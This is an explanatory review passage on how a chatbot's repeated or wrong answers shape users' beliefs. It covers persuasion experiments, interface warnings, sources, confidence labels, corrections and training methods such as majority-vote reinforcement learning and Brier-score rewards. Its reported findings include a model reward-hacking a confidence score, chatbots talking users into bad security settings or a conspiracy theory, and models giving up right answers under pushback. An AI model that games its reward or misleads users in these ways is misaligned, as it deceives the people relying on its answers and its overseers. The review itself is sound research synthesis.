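The eight weeks of quiet argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. These effects were equivalent to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500. The 1-point shift was too small to distinguish from zero.

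The main reason for the difference may seem to be that the chatbot rarely found an opening. It raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was meant to persuade never encountered it. Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on users who did encounter the argument by dividing the overall effect by the extra share of people reached:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

This is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The mentions were also shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one. A passing remark about basic income in a chat about household budgets gives the user little to think about.

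More mentions did not seem to make the chatbot more persuasive. Velez and colleagues used people's earlier conversations to predict how often the subject would come up. The third of users with the highest predictions had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the lowest, but their opinions did not move further. Weekly surveys also showed no clear growth in the effect. But the two groups averaged only 1.9 and 0.8 persuasive conversations, so the study provides little evidence about what ten or twenty mentions would do.

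Users with the persuasive version were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Their trust in it did not measurably fall.

This experiment is closer to a test of repetition than those by Jones and colleagues, because the chatbot kept taking the same side on one issue. It is good evidence that a chatbot won't always win people over gradually by repeating a suggestion. But most participants held a view that the chatbot opposed, and they hadn't asked for its opinion. A gardener who asks about beans has no opposing view and reads the whole answer, so even the first reply is more like the open conversation. None of these studies measured the added effect of a second open conversation making the same case.

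### From belief to action

A chatbot's influence on what people say may not extend to what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. Discussing this with ChatGPT-5.5 or another person made no difference to what they chose. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 South Korean employees chose investments for a pension and then received an AI recommendation. Those who changed their choices typically moved about halfway toward the recommendation.

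Both studies concerned decisions that people may have had firm preferences about, and neither tested false instructions. People seem more willing to follow a chatbot's instructions on a technical task they don't understand. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025), 15 people set up the security of a Windows computer with a chatbot's help. Each person completed five tasks, such as choosing a password or configuring a firewall. The chatbot gave good advice on the first three tasks and bad advice on the last two. Eight people followed all of the bad advice and four followed some of it.

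Participants were most suspicious of advice that clashed with what they already knew, such as turning off the automatic screen lock. They generally trusted advice to run several antivirus programs at once, because the chatbot's explanation that one program might catch a threat another missed sounded right. Advice to boil beans sounds plausible for a similar reason, since boiling does kill most germs.

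The study's conditions made it easy to obey the chatbot. The task descriptions told participants to act on its advice, they could not look anything up online, and they were using a borrowed virtual computer, so a mistake would not harm them. With 15 participants and no group that received only good advice, the study can't show how often people would follow bad advice at home. Its title describes someone following an instruction without believing it. If people sometimes do this, repetition could change what they do without changing what they believe, perhaps by wearing down their objections.

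Some false instructions become obvious as soon as someone tries to follow them. *Lost in Instructions* (2026) studied blind people who used AI-rewritten manuals to assemble and operate household products. The AI told them to look for parts that didn't exist and to listen for a click that never came. Mistakes in the order of the steps often stopped them from continuing. When the AI gave directions for the wrong step, they usually noticed and asked again. A chatbot that repeated one of these directions would have trouble persuading anyone, because the user still couldn't follow it.

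### Why harmless jars teach so little

Jones and colleagues point out that feedback in everyday life often arrives late, has several possible explanations or never comes at all. All three problems can occur in home canning, where a badly processed jar of beans gives no immediate sign that anything is wrong.

A short calculation shows how little a harmless jar proves. Suppose that an unsafe method leaves toxin in one jar in 1,000, a figure invented for illustration. A jar would then be harmless for certain if the method were safe, and 99.9% of the time if it were not. For a gardener who starts out 50% sure that the method is safe, the probability after *n* harmless jars is

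*P*(safe) = 1 / (1 + 0.999ⁿ)

This comes to 51% after 50 jars and 55% after 200. By contrast, if a wrong step in assembling a shelf would fail 95% of the time, a single success should raise the same person's confidence from 50% to 95%.

Few people make this calculation, and a gardener who has eaten 50 jars without trouble will probably feel much more than 51% sure. If the gardener asks again and gets the same advice, it appears to agree with the gardener's own experience.

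The harmless jars could also make the gardener trust the chatbot more about other things. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of participants on the last question if feedback had shown it to be right every time, and 55% if it had been right half the time. That feedback was always accurate, but a gardener who mistakes a lucky outcome for a correct answer might likewise be quicker to follow the chatbot's next instruction.

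## Which interface changes make users less likely to be misled?

A gardener whose badly processed jars all seem fine can't tell from them that the chatbot's canning advice was wrong, so a useful warning would have to come from the chatbot or the software around it. Designers could act before the gardener reads the first answer, change how that answer looks, change what happens when the chatbot repeats it, or improve how the chatbot takes it back. Researchers have tested several measures for first answers and corrections, though often without a chatbot, but nobody seems to have tested one for repeated answers.

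### Before the first answer

Many chatbots display a warning that their answers may contain mistakes. Experiments on the illusory truth effect suggest that general warnings like this do little to reduce the effect. In the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues, the effect size of repetition was 0.34 when researchers warned participants before the first reading that some statements might be false, and 0.44 when they didn't. The difference was not statistically significant after allowing for other differences between the studies. Warnings just before the final truth ratings made almost no difference (0.38 with a warning, 0.37 without).

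One experiment that Ye and colleagues cite found that a warning before the first reading weakened the effect of repetition on belief, so some warnings may work. But a warning that covers every answer doesn't help users decide which one to doubt, and people who see it every day will probably stop reading it.

Telling people which statements are false works much better. Repetition had an effect of 0.43 when participants weren't told and −0.18 when they were, so those who were told rated repeated false statements slightly less true than new ones. The table shows how much each way of telling them changed the effect.

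| Indication that a statement is false | Change in the effect of repetition | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| Label, such as "disputed by fact-checkers" | +0.04 (not significant) | 5 |
| Qualifier, such as "it is unlikely that" | −0.57 | 7 |
| Sign that the source is unreliable | −0.73 | 16 |
| Feedback straight after the statement | −0.91 | 2 |
| Feedback after all the statements | −1.12 | 7 |

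The order of these estimates is uncertain because they come from few results. The weak result for labels may also depend on their wording. Ye and colleagues report that in earlier research, labelling information as disputed had little effect, while labelling it as false eliminated the effect of repetition.

Labels can also do harm. Repetition had a larger effect (0.70) when researchers marked statements as true than when they left them unmarked, although this difference disappeared under some assumptions about missing data. A "verified" badge on a wrong answer might therefore make its repetition more persuasive.

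A chatbot can rarely use the measures that work best, because they depend on someone knowing that the statement is false. The researchers in these experiments knew this, but a chatbot that could reliably detect that its advice about the boiling-water bath was false would probably not give it.

*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) examined when models take back a wrong answer without being asked. The models sometimes failed to do so even when they marked the same answer as wrong in response to a separate question. Whether a model took an answer back depended on an internal signal of whether it was treating the answer as true. When the researchers pushed this signal towards "true", the model retracted less, and when they pushed it towards "false", it retracted much more. If a model has learned a canning myth as fact, the signal will probably indicate "true", and the chatbot will give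 no warning.

Another approach is to have users judge an answer when they first read it. The meta-analysis found an effect of only 0.10 when people did this, compared with 0.42 after an unrelated task and 0.47 after just reading or listening. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) tested this approach with claims about invented products in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*.

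In the first experiment, 527 adults each read 60 claims, with labels marking some as advertising and others as the results of scientific studies. For half the participants, 20% of the claims were advertising, and for the other half, 60% were. Shortly afterwards, everyone rated how true these claims and 60 new ones seemed. Repeated claims got higher ratings than new ones, whatever the share of advertising. Claims that had carried a bright red "Advertising" label did not get significantly lower ratings than the other repeated claims.

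The second experiment had 519 new participants and differed only in that they rated each claim's truth when they first read it. With this change, participants gave repeated and new claims similar ratings. The advertising label now had a small effect too. Bell and colleagues suggest that people who judge a claim may remember their verdict and use it later instead of relying on how familiar the claim feels. Because the two experiments ran separately, comparing them provides weaker evidence than comparing randomly assigned groups would.

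A chatbot could imitate this by asking "How likely do you think this is to be right?" after an important answer. Nobody seems to have tested whether this would reduce the effect of repeating an answer. The question would interrupt the user, and people asked to rate every answer would probably start clicking without thinking. The protection also seems to fade within days.

The bigger problem is that a novice may misjudge the answer. For example, a gardener may decide at the first reading that a boiling-water bath sounds safe. Rating the answer might stop repetition from making it more convincing, but the gardener would still believe it.

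### Explanations, sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed test of how a chatbot's answer should look. In its first stage, 16 people each used ChatGPT to answer three questions, such as whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of the 48 tasks, and participants ended up agreeing with the wrong answer in nine of them. Their confidence in those nine answers averaged 6.15 out of 7, slightly higher than the 5.97 average when they agreed with a right answer.

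Participants then did the same tasks again, using follow-up prompts such as "Explain step by step" or "I think you are wrong. Try again." They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 tasks. Their confidence rose in 19 tasks, fell in eight and stayed the same in 20. When Kim and colleagues asked why it had risen, participants' reasons included seeing sources, receiving more information and getting the same answer from ChatGPT several times. This is direct evidence that some users treat a chatbot's repetition as a reason for confidence, but the study was too small and uncontrolled to measure how much repetition increases confidence.

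The main experiment had 308 American participants. Each answered eight difficult two-option questions with help from an invented chatbot called Theta, which gave one prepared response per question. A response could include an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither, and every participant saw each combination once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. Nobody told participants whether they or Theta had been right.

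| Theta's response | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Confidence when Theta was right (1–7) | Confidence when Theta was wrong (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | 4.55 | 4.92 |
| With an explanation | 78% | 83% | 5.26 | 5.47 |
| With sources | 73% | 68% | 5.50 | 5.43 |
| With both | 80% | 77% | 5.83 | 5.61 |

In a study by Kim and colleagues, adding sources to an answer made participants more likely to accept it if it was right and less likely if it was wrong. Adding an explanation made them more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. When answers had neither sources nor an explanation, participants accepted wrong ones more often than right ones because the study used questions that most people get wrong.

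When Theta was wrong, participants' average confidence in their own final answer was about half a point higher with sources than without. Some of this increase could come from people who used the sources to find the right answer. But 68% of participants still accepted the wrong answer, and some of them may have become more confident in it because it came with sources.

Adding sources to a wrong answer with no explanation increased the time participants spent on a question from 0.89 to 1.39 minutes, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't click. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway. Most of their answers were still wrong, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

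Participants also accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (70%, compared with 83% when it was consistent). One explanation stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share about half. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves, so something else about those three questions may have contributed to the difference.

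Kim and colleagues suggest automatically detecting and highlighting contradictions. This could help when a chatbot's answers vary, but if it gives the same wrong answer and the same reasons every time, there is no contradiction to highlight. For such cases, they suggest adding other measures, such as encouraging users to check sources.

Whether a chatbot should leave out explanations depends on how often it is right. If it is right with probability *a*, the user's accuracy is

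accuracy = *a* × *P*(accept | right) + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *P*(accept | wrong))

At the rates in the table, users do better with sources alone than with sources and an explanation only if the chatbot is right less than about 57% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time and users still accepted its answers at the same rates, they would be right 69% of the time with sources alone and 74% with both. So a measure that protects people from errors can still leave them worse off overall, by making them reject more right answers.

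Explanations can also discourage follow-up questions, which matters when a chatbot repeats an error. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, 65% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question after a bare answer, but only 28% did after an explanation. A gardener who reads a satisfying explanation of how boiling kills germs may never ask the question that would expose the mistake.

### When sources are bad or missing

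The benefit of sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment depended on good links. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 Americans answers from Google's AI search on subjects such as vaccines and gun control. Adding reference links increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. Broken, irrelevant or invented links raised trust as much as valid ones.

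In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect when they attached random citations to a chatbot's answers. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, either because of what they found or because people who already had doubts were more likely to check.

A link can provide useful evidence, but it can also make users trust a claim that the linked page doesn't support. If a chatbot backs its canning advice with a link to a page about growing beans, many gardeners will trust the advice more and never open the page. Quoting the relevant passage beside the claim would make checking easier and might help users notice an irrelevant source.

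Software can also flag answers that have no source, which doesn't require checking whether they are right. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) asked 21 online workers to compare pairs of responses. One response in each pair was worse because the researchers had given the model poor material or none. Participants picked the better response as more trustworthy in 84 of 300 comparisons at first, and in 165 of 300 after seeing truthful notes. Depending on the comparison, the notes listed the sources, identified a response as having no traceable origin, or described what a response had left out.

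The sample was small, and six workers did much of the work. Participants also saw a good response beside a poor one, whereas a chatbot user normally sees only one response. Some still preferred the poorer response because it was clearer or gave more practical advice. A short list of steps for boiling beans could be persuasive for the same reason, even with a note that it has no source.

### What a confidence indicator means to users

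A chatbot could also display how confident it is in each answer. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people about such indicators and found that they understood "confidence" in very different ways. Some thought a percentage meant the probability that the answer was right. Others thought it meant the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One participant thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

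In an experiment with 5,151 Americans, each participant saw one chatbot answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and most participants also saw a confidence indicator, sources or both. The researchers assigned high and low confidence at random, regardless of whether the answer was right.

On average, people rated the accuracy of answers labelled high confidence at 3.77 out of 5 and those labelled low confidence at 3.62. The difference between right and wrong answers was almost the same (3.77 and 3.62). An uninformative label therefore affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right, though both effects were small. People who saw a label often rated the answer no differently from people who saw none.

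Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the confidence labels no longer affected their trust. Across right and wrong answers combined, trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among those who had seen a high-confidence label and 0.41 among those who had seen a low-confidence one. Warren and colleagues think people judge confident errors especially harshly and suggest that chatbots should err on the side of low confidence. Some of the difference may simply be because high-confidence labels had initially raised trust, so it had further to fall.

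Drawing attention to an AI's uncertainty may also make people doubt its right answers. Li and Aral found that highlighting text in colours that showed the AI's certainty made people trust its answers less, even when some of the highlights indicated high certainty. Participants always saw at least some low-certainty highlights, so the result doesn't show what high-certainty highlights would do alone.

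If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, a confidence indicator based on how often its answers agree would give that answer the highest possible score. The user would then see the false answer again, this time marked as nearly certain.

Users might also not look for an indicator when they ask about preserving beans. In a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users by Warren and colleagues, 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot is unsure about health advice, but only 59% did for everyday needs such as recipes. The beans question looks like a request for a recipe, although a mistake could be deadly. Software that decides when to show a warning would need to detect danger in questions that seem harmless.

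### When the chatbot repeats itself

Some of the best evidence for treating repeated answers differently comes from medicine. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examines six systems in which several AI agents act as medical specialists, discuss a case and agree on an answer. In 98% of the 14,400 cases that an automated auditor checked, agents repeated their initial views during the discussion instead of going back to the evidence.

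In one case, an agent chose the right answer but misread a specimen label in the image as a surgical clamp. The other agents built on this description, and all of them eventually agreed on a wrong answer. Final decisions also came to depend more on the agents' assigned specialties. The auditor found this bias in 35% of first attempts to combine the agents' views and 69% of third attempts.

The 98% figure somewhat overstates the problem because it counts a case even if repetition occurred at only one step. When Zhu and colleagues counted each step separately, the rate was 87%. In a test against medical experts on 400 examples of various failures, the auditor missed six failures and raised 48 false alarms. An agent that repeats itself may also be right. Still, the results show that a discussion between AI agents can look like a series of checks when the agents have done little checking.

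Zhu and colleagues advise clinicians: "Do not treat repeated agreement as a second opinion." They argue that a later agent's answer is reassuring only if the agent returns to the original material and adds evidence, identifies missing information or challenges an unsupported claim. They also recommend that multi-agent systems show the evidence for an answer, how the agents voted, and any unresolved disagreements. They did not test whether this advice or these displays would improve clinicians' decisions.

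The same rule suggests marking answers that an ordinary chatbot repeats without new evidence. The software could check whether the chatbot had searched for information, read a document or done a calculation since it last gave the answer. If not, the software could add a note such as "Same answer as before. No new sources checked." Unlike a "false" label, this note would be accurate even when neither the chatbot nor the software could detect the error.

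A message that says "same answer as before" and points out the missing evidence is untested, and two findings suggest it would help only a little. Students in Weaver and colleagues' experiment who read an opinion in three identical emails still thought it was more popular, even when they knew one person had sent all three. Bell and colleagues' participants ignored a prominent label when they were only reading. Some users might also take "same answer as before" as praise for the chatbot's consistency, so the part about missing evidence would matter more.

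Most of the answers a good chatbot repeats will be right, and the note would appear on those too, so a test should include both right and wrong answers. The note would work well if people who saw a marked restatement were no more confident than people who saw no restatement, and no less confident in the right answers. If it lowered confidence in every answer, it would act only as another general warning.

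Another untested option is for the chatbot to restate its earlier claims less often. When the gardener asks how large the pot should be, the chatbot could answer without repeating that the method is safe. Users would then have fewer chances to become familiar with the claim. They would lose little in a short conversation, but in a long one they may need reminders, and a summary has to repeat the main points.

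The software could also check an answer before repeating it by asking the same model the question in a fresh conversation, without the earlier answer. This can reveal errors that vary between attempts, but not errors the model makes consistently. In the first worked example, 30 of every 100 answers were wrong. One fresh check would produce a different answer for 14 of these and the same wrong answer for the other 16.

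Right answers can change too, which would cause false alarms. If 10% of them changed in the fresh conversation, the check would also flag seven right answers. For the newer model in the same section, which was right 90% of the time, the check would catch only one or two errors in every 100 answers and flag nine right ones. A user who saw those alerts would soon ignore them or start doubting a chatbot that was usually right. Each check would also take extra time and computing power.

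Telling users that an answer passed the check could be worse than telling them nothing, because they might take "checked again" to mean that someone had verified the answer. Warren and colleagues' participant took high confidence to mean the same thing. It may be safer to run the check in the background and alert users only when the answers differ on something important. Displaying several answers at once would let users see the differences themselves, but identical wrong answers could reassure them.

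Asking a second model, or using a cross-model probe, would catch some errors that the first model always repeats, but it would cost more and miss errors that both models make. Nobody appears to have tested how users react when they see a second model's verdict alongside a chatbot's repeated answer.

Of these options, providing an outside source has the strongest evidence behind it, although Kim and colleagues tested sources only with first answers. When the gardener asks "are you sure?", the chatbot could find a canning guide and quote its instructions for green beans instead of defending its earlier reply. The chatbot should leave its own answer out of the search, as with a re-asked question.

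### When the chatbot takes an answer back

If the chatbot finds such a guide and corrects itself, the gardener may still remember the false claim. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* notes that corrections reduce people's reliance on misinformation but usually don't eliminate it. Psychologists call this remaining reliance the continued influence effect. A gardener who accepts the correction might still use the big pot next summer.

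One explanation is that people remember the claim better than the correction. According to *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* (Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues, 2025), people may recall a false claim along with the fact that it was wrong, or the claim may just feel familiar. As memory of the correction fades, familiarity has more influence. *Correcting fake news headlines after repeated exposure* points out that repeated misinformation is more likely to come to mind when people forget the details. A claim that a chatbot restated five times before correcting it may therefore be harder to stop believing than one it made once.

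This explanation once led researchers to worry that repeating a false claim in order to correct it could make people believe it more than before. Wahlheim and colleagues cite some support for this worry from a study in which repeated fake news headlines later seemed truer even though they had carried warning labels.

Current evidence gives little support for this kind of backfire. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* tried to reproduce an earlier study in which correcting vaccine myths had failed, and found no backfire effect. Wahlheim and colleagues cite several other careful studies that also found none. In one, people read corrections that included both the false and the true information, then rated their beliefs immediately and a month later. Belief in the false statements rose again over the month, mainly among people who had forgotten the corrections, but never exceeded its original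 level. Ye and colleagues also conclude that the danger is smaller than researchers feared.

A correction can help by repeating the false claim, if it clearly marks the claim as false. *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections* supports this, as do earlier experiments by Wahlheim's group. In those earlier experiments, people who saw the false headline marked as incorrect before the true one remembered the facts better, and had more accurate beliefs about what they remembered, than people who saw only the true one. Seeing the two headlines together seems to help people remember that the true one replaced the false one.

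The best kind of reminder may depend on how many times people have seen the false claim. After two exposures, showing people the false details worked better than asking them to recall those details, but after one exposure it worked worse. A chatbot that has repeated an error should therefore probably state explicitly what it got wrong.

For the gardener, a good correction might read: "I told you earlier that a boiling-water bath is safe for green beans. That was wrong, because botulism spores can survive boiling. Use a pressure canner." The chatbot should also ask about any jars the gardener has already filled. If it just started recommending a pressure canner, the gardener would have to notice the contradiction unaided. The software could also attach the correction to the original message, so that someone who scrolls back for the recipe sees it. Neither measure seems to have been tested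 on repeated chatbot errors.

An experiment with chatbots shows that a thorough correction can work. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a chatbot persuaded participants to believe a conspiracy theory more strongly. The researchers then told participants that the chatbot had misled them, and a separate instance of the model rebutted each false claim the first had made. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its level before the first conversation.

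This correction was much stronger than what a user would normally get. It came with an announcement from the researchers and answered every false claim. The researchers could instruct the model to do this because they knew the claims were false. They also measured the effect right after the correction, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement lasted.

Making corrections more persuasive is risky because some chatbots, such as GPT-5.2, also retract many right answers when challenged. If the chatbot had correctly recommended a pressure canner and then retracted that advice when the gardener doubted it, a clear, memorable apology would help replace a true belief with a false one. The software could reduce this risk by showing a correction prominently only when the chatbot can quote an outside source for it.

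## Can training make a model's repetition more informative?

A note or a correction changes what users see around an answer without changing the model. Developers could also make the model's repetition more informative by training it to repeat right answers more reliably than wrong ones and to indicate in its wording how likely each answer is to be right.

Training a model only to be consistent would not make its repetition more informative. In the first worked example of re-asking, 70% of first answers were right, 10% were errors that the model always repeated, and 20% were errors that varied. Suppose training corrects half of the varying errors and makes the other half permanent. The model is now right 80% of the time, but re-asking no longer helps the user detect errors, because none of the remaining errors vary. Before training, an answer that stayed the same over several re-asks was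 right about 87% of the time. Now it is right 80% of the time, the same as any first answer.

### Rewarding agreement with the majority

Reinforcement learning scores a model's answers and makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores often come from an answer key. Test-time reinforcement learning needs no answer key. The model answers each question many times, and the software rewards the answers that match the most common one. Mehrish (2026) found in *CoRE* that this raised accuracy by an average of 20.4 percentage points across 42 combinations of models and tests.

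If a model usually gets a question wrong, though, training rewards the wrong answer. In the earlier voting example, a model gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With 64 samples, that answer wins the vote about 95% of the time, and training then makes it even more common. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that more samples make a wrong majority more stable but can't correct it. According to *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder.

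To examine how firmly an answer becomes fixed, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) trained small models with majority rewards on ten-option questions in *The Race Is Decided Early!* They treated a question as decided once the model gave one option a probability of 95%. In the question sets they kept training on for 300 steps, the models never switched to another answer on any of the 1,792 decided questions.

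When two options start out almost equally likely, a few early votes can give one a lead that the reward then widens. In one simulated example, the option that started out less likely won 30% of the time. A model could therefore learn to repeat a wrong answer every time because of a few unlucky samples.

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual problems while three small models trained on mathematics tests. The models learned to solve 0.7% of the problems but became less accurate on 21.6%. The decline depended heavily on the model. On one test, Llama 3.2 3B became less accurate on 53.8% of the problems, and Qwen3-4B on only 0.8%. On the problems Llama ended up failing or doing worse on, the right answer received about 58% of the votes at the start and almost none by the last third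 of training.

The size of this damage is uncertain. Lin and colleagues report that Llama's accuracy on the affected problems fell by an average of 63 percentage points, but its overall accuracy on the same test rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Losses that large on half the problems should have sharply lowered overall accuracy, so the two results probably come from different measurements.

Evidence also suggests that wrong votes often do little harm. A model usually trains on a batch of many questions at once. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that at practical batch sizes, less than 1% of the change in a model's output on a question came from that question's own reward. The effect of wrong votes therefore depends on whether they push the model in the same direction as one another, and in measurements on five models, they did not. Randomly reversing 20% of the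 rewards from an answer key also left the direction of training unchanged, but reversing the same share by a rule based on answer length changed it drastically.

Even so, majority training improved consistency more than knowledge. After 20 training steps, Qwen3-4B's single-answer accuracy on 500 new mathematics problems had risen by 23.7 percentage points, but the accuracy of a vote over 64 answers had risen by only 2.6. Training with an answer key raised single-answer accuracy by 26.2 points and vote accuracy by 9.9. On the training questions, answers matched the majority more often than they were correct, and this gap grew from 9 to 15 points during majority training. With the answer key, it stayed at 9 to 10 points.

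These studies conflict less than they seem to, because Lin's and Hwang's teams trained models repeatedly on the same questions, while Wilson's team tested a short run on varied questions. Wilson's team expects majority rewards to fail when training keeps returning to the same questions or when many questions share a misconception. Canning questions could share one. A model that recommends a boiling-water bath for green beans may also recommend it for carrots and sweetcorn, and the wrong majority votes on all three would then reinforce the same mistake.

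Lin and colleagues reduced the damage without an answer key by tracking how often the majority answer changed. Their method lowers the reward while the majority is unstable, gives small rewards to common minority answers, and often skips problems on which one answer has become dominant after competing with others. It cut the share of problems on which Llama got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%. But it can preserve a right answer only if the model sometimes gives that answer, so it can't help with an error that appears in every sample.

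### Where answers lose their variety

Training without majority rewards also makes answers more alike. A base model, which has only learned to predict text, usually becomes a chatbot in three further stages. It first learns to imitate example answers, then learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally goes through reinforcement learning.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much variety answers lost at each training stage of Olmo 3, a model whose developers published versions from every stage. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the changes as percentages of the base model's variety.

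| Version of Olmo 3 | Imitation | Better and worse pairs | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93 |

Most of the loss of variety came from imitation rather than reinforcement learning. The reasoning version had learned from the answers of just two other models, which may be why it lost so much variety so early. Reinforcement learning still had a large effect on some tasks. On a set of school mathematics problems, the version that answers directly lost 37% of the base model's variety to it.

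This result may not hold for other models, although *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) also found that the chat versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 wrote much less varied stories than the base models did. According to *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026), researchers disagree about which training method narrows a model's answers, and even whether a given method narrows or widens them.

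In Olmo 3, the wording often stayed varied while the meaning converged. A user who asks such a model the same question several times may get differently worded answers with the same content. These answers could seem more independent than they are. Experiments on repeated statements have found no evidence that paraphrasing makes repetition less persuasive.

Losing variety can also be good, because training removes many wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from the loss of variety among right answers, which accounted for 83% of the total loss on a test of following instructions and 38% on a set of programming tasks. They did not report how often the remaining errors recurred, which a user who asks again would need to know.

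### Scoring that rewards honest confidence

A model that always repeats itself could still be informative if it accurately stated its confidence in each answer. Most tests of language models discourage this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that the vast majority of popular tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average, so guessing never does worse than admitting ignorance, and developers have a reason to train models that guess.

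As a remedy, the paper proposes that test instructions state how confident a model should be before it answers. If the threshold is *t*, a right answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses *t* / (1 − *t*) points. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model with a 60% chance of being right would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it should abstain. With a 90% chance, it would average +0.6 and should answer.

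The Brier score also grades the stated confidence. The penalty is (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability that an answer is right, and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table shows the average penalty for different stated probabilities when a model has a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.25 |
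| 60% | 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24 |
| 80% | 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.28 |
| 100% | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 |

Whatever the true probability *q*, a model minimizes its average penalty by reporting *q* honestly, because the average penalty for a stated confidence *p* is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Only the first term depends on *p*, and it is zero when *p* equals *q*.

Used alone, the Brier score has a loophole. A model could give an absurd answer, state a confidence of 0% and receive no penalty. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close it by adding a point for a right answer:

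reward = *y* − (*p* − *y*)²

When the model reports its confidence honestly, its average reward is *q*². An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, while a deliberately wrong one earns 0, so the model gains by giving its best answer. Some other scores that encourage honesty lack this property. With a logarithmic penalty, for example, the honest 60% answer would earn about −0.07 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong one.

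Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward on questions that require combining facts from several passages. They compared it with the same model trained with a reward based only on whether the answer was right. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence.

| Test | Reward during training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
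|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of questions | Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 |
| Same kind of questions | With Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 |
| Six other tests | Right or wrong | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Six other tests | With Brier score | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training with the Brier reward made the model's confidence far more accurate, with almost no drop in the number of right answers. Prompting the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. On other kinds of questions, however, the Brier-trained model still had a calibration error of 0.21, and it sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right. Its confidence may therefore be less reliable on a gardener's question about beans, which may be very different from anything in the training set.

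*RL-ARC* (2026) later extended the method by also using the confidence that the model states while it is still reasoning. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found a weakness in the method, which is that it led to reward hacking in practical datasets. Models exploited the scoring of confidence instead of doing what it was meant to encourage.

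Even when a model is well calibrated, users may not be able to tell which of its answers to doubt. A model that is right 75% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 75% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a more realistic case in which a well-calibrated model gets 25% of its answers wrong. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding its less confident answers, the model would have to discard more than half of its right ones.

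Training with an answer key has an advantage over measuring agreement because it penalizes high confidence in a wrong answer, even if the model gives that answer every time. The model could learn to give the answer with less confidence, or to give a different one. This works only if the key is right and the training questions are similar enough to the ones users ask.

### Holding firm or giving way

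Developers can't simply train a model to always keep its answer or always change it when a user asks "are you sure?", because the first policy would preserve its errors and the second would discard its correct answers.

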